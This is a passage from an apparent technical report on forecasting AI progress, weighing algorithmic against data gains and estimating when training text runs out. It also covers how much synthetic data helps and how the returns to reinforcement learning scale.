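| Both, measured together | 1.57x | 15x |

The error range on the joint figure, 1.49x to 1.65x a year, corresponds to a total gain of between 11x and 20x, so noise alone doesn't explain the shortfall. The ablations showed the same pattern, with a joint gain of 7.9x instead of the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Gains measured one at a time overlap, and multiplying them counts the overlap twice.

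The overlap also makes it harder to say how much data and recipes each contributed. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 baseline, a developer who switched to the new data first would save 12x from the data and then only 1.25x from the recipe. One who switched recipes first would save 3.7x from the recipe and then about 4x from the data. Averaging over the two orders gives about 7x for data and about 2.1x for recipes. Data still contributes more, but the size of its lead depends on which change is counted first.

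The experimenters describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. This is compatible with the missing factor of three, because an additive model can fit most of the grid well and still be inaccurate in the corner that matters most for a forecast. The 88% refers to benchmark points across all 49 combinations, each trained only once, while the 15x compares the oldest and newest corners of the grid in units of compute.

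The largest runs used about one sixty-thousandth of the compute of Chinchilla, a 2022 model. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, which a frontier developer would have to repeat many times. Small runs make recipes look worse than they are, because much of the work on recipes went into keeping very large runs stable or fitting them into memory, and those problems don't arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The Pile, a varied collection with scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, but a test of programming or law might well have reversed that. All of this biases the result towards data, by an amount that nobody has measured.

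### Why catching up is faster than moving the frontier

In 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated much faster progress. He used models released between 2023 and 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, he identified the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it, and fitted a line through them. The median rate at which the required compute fell was 16x a year, and an average weighted towards the scores with better data was almost 60x a year.

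This estimate measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. The effective-compute framework is instead meant to estimate how much the best model will improve because of better algorithms, given its developer's compute. Catch-up can be much faster because a follower can train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, while the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI's review describes an early case in which DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

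Higher inference compute also offsets some of the savings in training compute. The researcher checked his trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it on benchmarks and used about an eleventh of the training compute, which amounts to a 46x reduction per year. But it is a reasoning model, and it produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. The estimate doesn't count this inference compute.

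The trend lines are uncertain because most rest on fewer than ten models, and the yearly rates for single scores range from 2x to 30,000x. The researcher's overall estimate of 20x a year therefore has a wide 80% interval, from 2x to 200x. It is still the most relevant estimate here for predicting how soon a smaller or less careful company could reproduce today's best model. It is unsuitable for forecasting the next record on the ECI, because it includes efficiency gains that followers can make but leaders can't.

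| Estimate | What it compares | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 trend fit | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.5–64x) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark-based capability of frontier models | 6x (1–50x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1x |
| Gundlach (speedrun) | Loss of a small model on fixed data | 1.6x |
| Recipe-and-data grid | Ten benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57x (1.49–1.65x) |
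| MIRI researcher's catch-up estimate | Cheapest model at a given benchmark score | 16–60x |

### How much is left for algorithms once data is set aside

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Epoch AI's review calls his argument the best case for this view. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks models will face. They also pay a great deal for training data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. The grid experiment is close to a test Millidge had proposed, and the result came out as he expected.

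Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that the learning algorithm itself has probably improved by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5x for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x for tricks they left out. He treats longer context windows, reinforcement learning and the ability to use tools as important changes that a compute multiplier doesn't describe well.

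That conflicts with Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic progress had reached about 4x a year, which would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years. As one reader pointed out, Amodei was describing the current rate, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when more of the easy improvements were still available. He suspects that some gains are being counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of its computing power in use drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to keep busy. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but a forecaster who has already counted all the new chips at 60% would be adding the same gain again.

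As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a reduction of roughly 600x. He suggests 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from software tuned to the hardware and 8x from better data. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so the check shows that his account is possible but doesn't rule out a larger share for algorithms and a smaller one for data.

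The strongest replies came from readers who thought Byrnes had counted too few inventions. Recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 combine many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and one commenter estimated that a new optimizer, Muon, gives a gain of about 2x by itself. A member of the Gundlach team answered that their study deliberately stopped in mid-2023. Byrnes had allowed only 3x to 5x for all improvements beyond the Transformer and Chinchilla, but raised this to 10x after the criticism. Another commenter compared Gopher, from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, which the commenter took as evidence that DeepMind had better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain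 the result equally well. Comparing finished models can't show which explanation is right, so the grid experiment is useful despite its small scale.

In reply to Millidge, Gundlach estimates that better data quality alone, at a fixed dataset size, gave a gain of two to four times over the period. When the software engineer Andrej Karpathy reproduced the largest GPT-2 model on a modern educational dataset, he needed fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with roughly 100 billion for the original. OpenAI had trained its model on the same small collection many times, and Gundlach thinks much of the three- to fourfold saving came from avoiding this repetition rather than from better text. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath.

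Much of the remaining dispute comes from measuring progress in different ways. The 2024 trend fit and the ablations measure loss on general text. Adding more mathematics problems or expert-written answers reduces that loss only a little but can raise benchmark scores a lot. So data can account for most of the rise in benchmark scores even though Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the fall in loss to a few scale-dependent changes. The benchmark evidence matters more for forecasting the ECI. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as better algorithms or better data under either measure, because it needs both a new training method and a new kind of task to train on.

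### What slower growth in compute would do

The gains from better algorithms depend on the scale of compute, so it is a mistake to lower a forecast of compute growth without also revising the forecast of algorithmic progress. Many forecasters treat the two as independent trends and multiply them, changing only the compute growth rate if compute growth slows.

The 63% example shows how large the error can be. When compute grows by 4.1x a year, the efficiency of a modern Transformer relative to an LSTM grows by 1.63x, so effective compute by that measure grows by 4.1 × 1.63, or 6.7x a year. The two rates imply that efficiency rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute growth fell to 2x a year, efficiency would grow by 2^0.35, or about 1.27x, and effective compute by 2.5x. A forecaster who kept the old 1.63x would predict 3.3x. After three years, the prediction would be about twice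 as high as it should be, at 35x instead of 16x.

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by adding 63% a year to a curve of capability against compute drawn from recent Transformers. The curve already includes the benefit these models get from scale, so this would count that benefit twice. The forecaster should add only improvements over current models. For recipes, the grid experiment suggests a rate closer to 1.2x a year than to 3x, at least in small runs.

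How much this matters at the frontier depends on whether future improvements resemble past ones. Gundlach and colleagues studied nothing after 2023, and most of the total gain they estimate comes from a single change of architecture. Epoch AI's review cites contrary evidence that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Data filtering might therefore keep improving even if compute growth slows, though it draws on a limited stock of text. But slower compute growth could still prevent developers from discovering some useful algorithms, because an algorithm that helps only in large runs may look mediocre, or even harmful, in small ones.

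Until someone repeats these experiments at much larger scales, a forecast that assumes compute growth will slow should give a range. In the example above, effective compute would grow 3.3x a year if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute at all, and 2.5x a year if it depended on compute as strongly as the Transformer's advantage did.

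## Estimating how long training data will last and what synthetic data adds

Better filtering can only select from existing text, and people write new text much more slowly than developers have been enlarging their training sets. The stock of usable text, the size of the largest training sets and their yearly growth are enough to estimate roughly when the supply will run out.

### Calculating the crossing date

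*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock from the indexed web, the part that search engines can find. This table follows the same method, using one central value for each input.

| Step | Values | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text on the indexed web | 250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token | 440 trillion |
| Text good enough to train on | 10–40% of the raw text, here 20% | 88 trillion |
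| Value when models read it several times | 3–5 times as much, here 4 | 350 trillion |

The last row is an effective stock, which accounts for training on the same text more than once. A model learns something from a second pass over a text, though less than from new text, so training repeatedly on 88 trillion tokens can be worth training once on 350 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues put the raw stock somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, probably because they simulated each input over a range and some of the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. Their summary gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

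The largest training sets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and the historical growth rate was 2.4x a year. At that rate, training sets would grow 35-fold and match the stock of 350 trillion tokens in ln 35 / ln 2.4, or about 4.1 years. That would happen in 2028, the same year as the published median, which has an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. New web pages hardly affect the result, since the stock grows by at most about 10% a year.

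Training compute gives a second estimate of demand for data. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6ND becomes D = √(20C/6). A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore use about 410 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected runs of that size in 2028 as well.

Developers who train small models on more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends will reach the limit sooner. At fixed compute, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of k requires √k times as much data. A factor of 5 requires 2.2 times as much and brings the crossing date forward by about 11 months. A factor of 100 requires 10 times as much and brings it forward by 2.6 years, to 2025. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 70B exceeded the Chinchilla ratio by a factor of about 10.

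The crossing date is less uncertain than the stock, because at growth of 2.4x a year, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years. An error in the growth rate can matter more, and the rate seems to have fallen, judging by recent open models. If the 2024 trend had continued, the largest training sets of 2026 would have nearly 60 trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion, and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, about 70% of which came from a collection that Nvidia had published. These models may not represent the frontier, where developers seldom publish the sizes of their training sets.

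### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

An earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Lower-quality text would last until between 2032 and 2040, and images until about 2039 or 2046, depending on the projection.

The first of these dates passed without a halt because researchers changed their minds about which text was usable. The 2022 forecast assumed that about half of all high-quality data came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which implied a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times without much harm raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Neither increase came from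 finding a large new store of text. The effective stock depends on training methods, so another improvement in them could move the date again.

The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts the stock at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens. Training sets have recently grown 2.7x a year, so a frontier run could use the whole stock before 2030. The report also suggests that this growth may slow because training models to reason needs little human text. DeepSeek's R1 model used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens during training.

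Progress wouldn't stop as soon as developers reached the data limit, because they could keep enlarging their models while holding the data fixed. Villalobos and colleagues use the 2022 Chinchilla formula to calculate that this could deliver gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before plateauing.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to stretch a fixed stock of data is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this, and the curve they fitted to their results puts the maximum benefit of repetition at 3 to 15 times the original data. The 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues relied on these experiments but capped the benefit at 5 times, because reaching the higher figure would take an impractical number of passes through the data.

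*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a developer could go with fixed data and unlimited compute. The researchers trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, both more passes over the data and more parameters eventually raised the loss on unseen text, because the models were memorising the training set. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues' curve has no such turning point, partly because they left out most of the runs that had overfitted.

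Much of the problem came from too little regularisation, a term for techniques that discourage memorising. The researchers used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

Training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions worked better still. An ensemble of 300-million-parameter models had an estimated limit of 3.34, or 3.27 after the researchers retuned the individual models. Combining larger models with larger ensembles gave a limit that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

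If the factor of 5.17 held at full scale, it would delay the crossing date by nearly two years. But the experiment was far smaller than that, and its largest models had 140 times as many parameters per token as Chinchilla. Training a single model at that ratio on 75 trillion tokens of distinct text, with eight passes, would take about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about ten times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for the largest feasible run in 2030.

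These methods are more likely to help first with small, valuable collections. In a test that continued training an existing model on mathematical web pages, an ensemble trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens beat the usual method trained on all 73 billion.

Changing the design of the model may also save data. *It's All Training* (2026), a study by the French developer PleIAs and several universities, compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model. The mixture-of-experts model reached the same final loss with about 32% as many tokens. It had 13.2 billion parameters in total, while the ordinary model had 0.6 billion, so the saving may come from its greater capacity as well as its design. Both models also trained on synthetic text, so the ratio may differ for web pages.

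### Private text, new writing and video

Messaging apps and closed social networks hold a great deal of text that search engines can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that including it could raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the crossing date by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will use much of it, because doing so would violate users' privacy and because the text is split among competing companies. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

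Images and video are more plentiful than text. Counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, Villalobos and colleagues put the world's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, together roughly three times the raw text on the indexed web. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that other media could triple the available data, but in 2025 it raised that to tenfold or more. Even a tenfold increase would last only 2.3 years if training sets grew by 2.7x a year.

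The larger uncertainty is whether a second of video teaches a model anything comparable to 30 tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Aghajanyan and colleagues found some synergy between text and other media when a model trained on an even mix. That result supports using video, but it doesn't show how much text a given amount of video can replace. Without that figure, a stock of video measured in tokens is little help in estimating how long progress in writing or reasoning could continue.

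### Where the information in synthetic data comes from

Developers can generate almost any amount of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. How useful such text is for training depends on what a new model can learn from it that it couldn't have learned as easily from the original data.

| Kind | How developers make it | Source of new information | Main limit |
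|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A model rephrases a real document | The document, plus what the generator knows | Supply of good documents |
| Generated textbooks | A model writes from a keyword or outline | Almost entirely the generator's own training | Errors and repetitive style |
| Filtered solutions | A model attempts problems and a program keeps the correct answers | The problems and the checker | Tasks with checkable answers |
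| Distillation | A model trains on a stronger model's outputs | The stronger model's data and training | The stronger model's abilities |

Rewriting can make existing facts easier for a model to learn, though it adds few new ones. A model may need to train on a fact in several different sentences before it can use it, and web pages often state it only once. Rewriting can also make explicit the reasoning that the original left implicit. In both cases, the developer uses compute to extract more from a fixed set of documents.

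Synthetic textbooks depend more heavily on the model that generates them. Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023, was trained mainly on generated textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. *It's All Training* recounts that relying on a single kind of text made this approach vulnerable to a loss of variety, and that later Phi models brought back selected web pages.

Filtering a model's outputs can add information that the model didn't have. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 50, keeping only the correct attempt adds log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, of information from the checker. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, a correct answer adds only 0.15 bits. Filtered solutions are therefore most useful on problems that the model solves only occasionally, so the supply of such problems matters for both synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

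The developer of the strongest model cannot distil a stronger one, but it can distil ensembles of its own models, as in the experiment with eight models. Kim and colleagues even found that training a new model on the outputs of an equally large one reduced the loss.

The categories overlap in practice. If a strong model rewrites text for a weak one, the weak model may learn from the strong model's knowledge as well as from the documents. This makes many results on synthetic data hard to interpret.

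### Model collapse

Training on generated text could also make models worse. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models lost information about the original human text, and their outputs grew more uniform and less realistic. This process is known as model collapse.

A simple example of this is a "model" that is just a bell curve fitted to 100 numbers. On average, the fitted curve's variance is 1% too small, because its centre shifts to match the sample. If each new curve is fitted only to 100 numbers drawn from the previous one, the average variance shrinks by another 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is 37% of the original, and rare values have mostly disappeared.

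Keeping the old data limits the loss of variance. If each new curve is fitted to all the numbers collected so far, including the 100 real ones, each new batch has less influence than the last. Round k then reduces the average variance by only 1/(100k²), and the total reduction stays below about 1.6%, however many rounds follow.

Mixing human and generated text also reduced the damage in experiments with language models. Villalobos and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), among others, for this result. Such mixing is closer to what developers do than training each model only on the previous one's output.

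Some researchers nevertheless argued that a single round of training on synthetic data could do harm. Dohmatob and colleagues reported in 2024 that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on simple stories. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim on a much larger scale. Rewritten web pages caused no such decline when mixed with real ones. Generated textbooks raised the loss in many areas, especially with small training sets, so the risk seems to depend on the kind of synthetic data. The study covered only one generation of training, so it can't rule out slower damage over several.

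### How much synthetic data helps, and in what mixture

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages or writing textbooks. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Models trained on a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when training sets were large.

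The best share of rewritten text in the training data was about 30%. For synthetic textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale. Larger models tolerated less synthetic text than smaller ones, so these percentages may not apply directly to frontier models.

The speed-up also comes partly from higher-quality text. The ordinary web pages were unfiltered, and the researchers compare rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia to aggressive filtering, so a developer who already filters carefully would probably gain less. The experiment shows that some synthetic text can be better than unfiltered web pages, but because the models had plenty of real text, it doesn't show how well synthetic text replaces real text that has run out.

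A later study comes closer to answering that. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again limited their models to 200 million real tokens, from 164,000 web documents. An 8-billion-parameter model generated up to 32 additions per document, and the researchers measured the loss on ordinary web text. They tried three methods:

- shuffling the rewritten versions among the other documents
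- joining all versions of a document into one long "megadoc"
- inserting short explanations into the original document that connect each part to the next.

The table shows the results with 32 additions per document. Data efficiency is how many times more real text the baseline would need to reach the same loss. The last column shows how many synthetic tokens it took to replace each extra real token.

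| Method | Synthetic tokens | Data efficiency | Benchmark gain | Synthetic tokens per real token replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rewrites | 3.7 billion | 1.48x | 5% | 39 |
| Joined rewrites | 3.7 billion | 1.64x | 6% | 29 |
| Inserted explanations | 2.2 billion | 1.80x | 9% | 14 |

With shuffled rewrites, adding nearly 19 times as much synthetic text as real text improved the model less than 50% more real text would have, and the gain had almost stopped growing. The other two methods showed fewer signs of a plateau. Their loss was 0.02 lower than that of shuffled rewrites with four additions per document, and 0.07 lower with 32.

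These gains came on top of well-tuned repetition and regularisation, and combined with the gains from ensembles. But the generator, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on vastly more text than the 200 million tokens available to the new model. The researchers argue that distillation doesn't explain the whole effect, partly because more capable student models gained more from the synthetic text. They are less confident of this for the inserted explanations, which gave the best result.

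*It's All Training* reports a much larger advantage for synthetic data. Its dataset, SYNTH, expands about 80 million tokens of source text, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended tasks than identical models trained on ordinary Wikipedia text or educational PDFs.

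Most of the facts in SYNTH come from Wikipedia, but other models generated the questions and reasoning. The developers trained those models on examples from a frontier model, so SYNTH also distils some of that model's abilities. The comparison models had only brief training in answering questions and stayed at chance on MMLU. The result shows that synthetic data can teach a small model useful skills efficiently, but it doesn't show that 80 million tokens of text contain enough information to replace a web-scale dataset. The SYNTH model scored well below a comparable open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on tests where broad web knowledge helps.

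Developers are already using synthetic text on a large scale. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text. If all of it went into the 20-trillion-token mixture, synthetic text made up at least 40% of the total, somewhat more than the share of rewritten text that worked best for Kang and colleagues.

The compute needed to generate synthetic text is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An 8-billion-parameter generator needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, while training a model with a trillion active parameters takes about 6 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Generating the text would therefore add only about 0.3% to the compute needed to train on it once. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter generator produced no better training text than an 8-billion-parameter one, but they tested this only on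 1-billion-parameter models. A frontier model might need a more capable generator.

### The experiment that would show whether synthetic data is an axis

Synthetic data would count as a scaling axis if each tenfold increase kept producing a predictable gain while the amount of real data stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues' 2026 study has the right design to test this but covers only about one and a half orders of magnitude, from one addition per document to 32. SYNTH expands its source text a thousandfold but provides only one point on the curve.

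A decisive experiment would hold the real text fixed and vary the synthetic text from an equal amount to at least 1,000 times as much. It would measure both loss on real text and scores on benchmarks that the generator's prompts don't target. Each synthetic run would need a comparison run that used the same total compute, including the compute used to generate the synthetic text, for more passes over the real text, larger models or ensembles.

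The generator should learn only from the same real text, so that it adds no outside knowledge. This is the hard part, because a generator trained on 200 million tokens can't follow instructions well enough to rewrite a document. Repeating the experiment with ten times as much real text would show whether having more of it raises any plateau.

If data efficiency plateaued at 1.8x, synthetic data would delay the crossing date only once, by about eight months at 2.4x growth. If data efficiency instead rose by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in synthetic text, a thousandfold increase would make the real text as useful as 3.4 times as much real text. That would delay the date by about 17 months, and adding more synthetic text would delay it further.

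## Judging the returns to reinforcement learning and the supply of training tasks

Like filtered synthetic data, reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards gets its new information from a program that checks results. Developers have used it to produce most of the reasoning models since o1. How much further it can improve models depends on how much capability each extra unit of compute adds and on how many good tasks developers can find.

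### How the training works

In the experiments of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, one round of training went roughly like this:

1. The developer picks a batch of tasks with checkable results, here 48 mathematics problems.
2. The model attempts each problem 16 times, writing up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt.
3. A grader gives each attempt a reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
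4. The training program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own reward. The difference is called the advantage.
5. The program adjusts the parameters so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in the others less likely.
6. The updated model attempts the next batch.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any wrong turns on the way to a right answer. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

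In reinforcement learning, a model gets very little feedback for the text it writes. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with next-word prediction, where the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and late in pretraining, when the model can already guess most of the text, a token still provides about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, it provides 0.47 bits.

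| Kind of training | Tokens per signal | Most information per token | Compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, late in pretraining | 1 | 3 bits | 1 |
| RL with 10,000-token attempts | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits | 1/30,000 |
| RL with million-token attempts | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits | 1/3,000,000 |

RL also needs compute to generate the attempts, which adds about a third to the cost per token by the 2N and 6N rules.

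These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord draws only cautious conclusions from them. Graders can give partial credit, so a reward can carry more than one bit. The reward also always concerns the task being trained, while much web text teaches nothing a user would want. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, yet it produced a strong reasoning model. The bit count explains why RL might scale badly, but finding out whether it does requires measuring how performance improves with RL compute.

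### Ord's comparison of two slopes

The best-known curves come from OpenAI's two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME exam. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares their slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

Scores rise 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute and about 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute or four in RL compute. This gives the rule that 10,000x more RL compute produces the same gain as 100x more inference compute. In general, matching a k-fold increase in inference compute takes a k²-fold increase in RL compute, so 10x more RL compute produces about the same gain as 3x more inference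 compute.

The result is sensitive to the ratio of the slopes because the ratio is an exponent. The rounded endpoints above give a ratio of 1.8 and a result of about 4,300x. A ratio of 1.5 would give 1,000x, and a ratio of 2.5 would give 100,000x.

Ord checks the rule in two other ways. A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, shows accuracy on a version of the same exam rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, an average of 15.5 points each. With about ten times o1's RL compute, o3 also matches o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 has a similar lead over o3, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison fits the rule only if we assume another tenfold increase. Newer models also benefit from other improvements, so comparing released models is a weak test of RL alone.

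Although performance rose slowly with RL compute, improving models through RL took little extra compute at first because developers started from so little of it. The next table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute affects total training compute.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8x |
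| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2x |

A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that xAI's RL compute already matched its pretraining compute. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that scaling RL would stop being cheap after one or two more jumps.

This part of the argument is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. His larger claim, that RL would need a millionfold increase to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, is much less well supported, because it combines the o1 slopes with two older estimates, one of them from board games, that a 100x increase in training has about the same effect as a 1,000x increase in inference.

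Two months later, Kourabi and Patel (2026) took nearly the opposite view in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. They argued that major capability gains were coming from increases in RL compute. Ord agrees that the first increases paid off well, so they disagree about the next ones. The ECI record showed no slowdown through September 2026, but the index can't isolate RL's contribution.

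### Separating better answers from longer ones

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and teaches it to make use of much longer ones, but only the second effect raises the cost of every answer.

Ord separated the gain from RL from the gain from longer answers, using data that Anson Ho and Arden Berg had collected at Epoch AI. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model it started from. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's accuracy against the number of tokens per answer, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a line through the points. The older model's point lies a little below that line. The vertical gap is the gain from RL at a fixed answer length, and the rise along the line to the longest answers is the gain from using more tokens.

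| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exam) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's.

Ho and Berg had concluded from the same data that about half the gain came from RL and half from longer reasoning. They measured the RL part by comparing Sonnet 3.7, with its separate reasoning stage switched off, to the older model. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model before answering. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty, and Ord's method corrects for it, so his reading is better on this narrow point.

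The comparison doesn't show that RL contributed only a tenth to a third of the improvement, because the older model couldn't have used 30 times as many tokens productively, just as GPT-4o gained little from extra attempts. The gains from RL and from using more tokens depend on each other, so the split depends on which is counted first, as it did for recipes and data. Ord's split is right for estimating what each answer will cost, but without RL, most of the gain in both columns would have been lost. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one company, at a time when RL compute was small, and a straight-line trend can't continue close to 0% or 100%.

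### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that inference compute is often the cheaper way to solve a task that either kind of compute could solve. It disputes how long the cost burden lasts and how much the o1 charts can prove.

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the saving over those eight months was about threefold, or roughly 5x a year. Epoch AI's very rough general estimate is 5–10x a year. At 10x a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Part of the trend may be an illusion, since small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in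 use. Falling prices also help only users who want last year's capability, since those who want the newest still pay the full price of long answers.

Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts and that the slopes rest on a handful of points. Ord can partly answer the first objection, because OpenAI later released a version with relative compute marked, but the second still holds. A more important objection is that the slope can change with the training recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a common older method. If developers had doubled the slope of o1's RL curve since 2024, matching the gain from 100x more inference would take 100x more RL, rather than 10,000x. Those experiments used far less compute than o1, so they show that such a change is possible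 but not that it has happened.

### Curves that flatten

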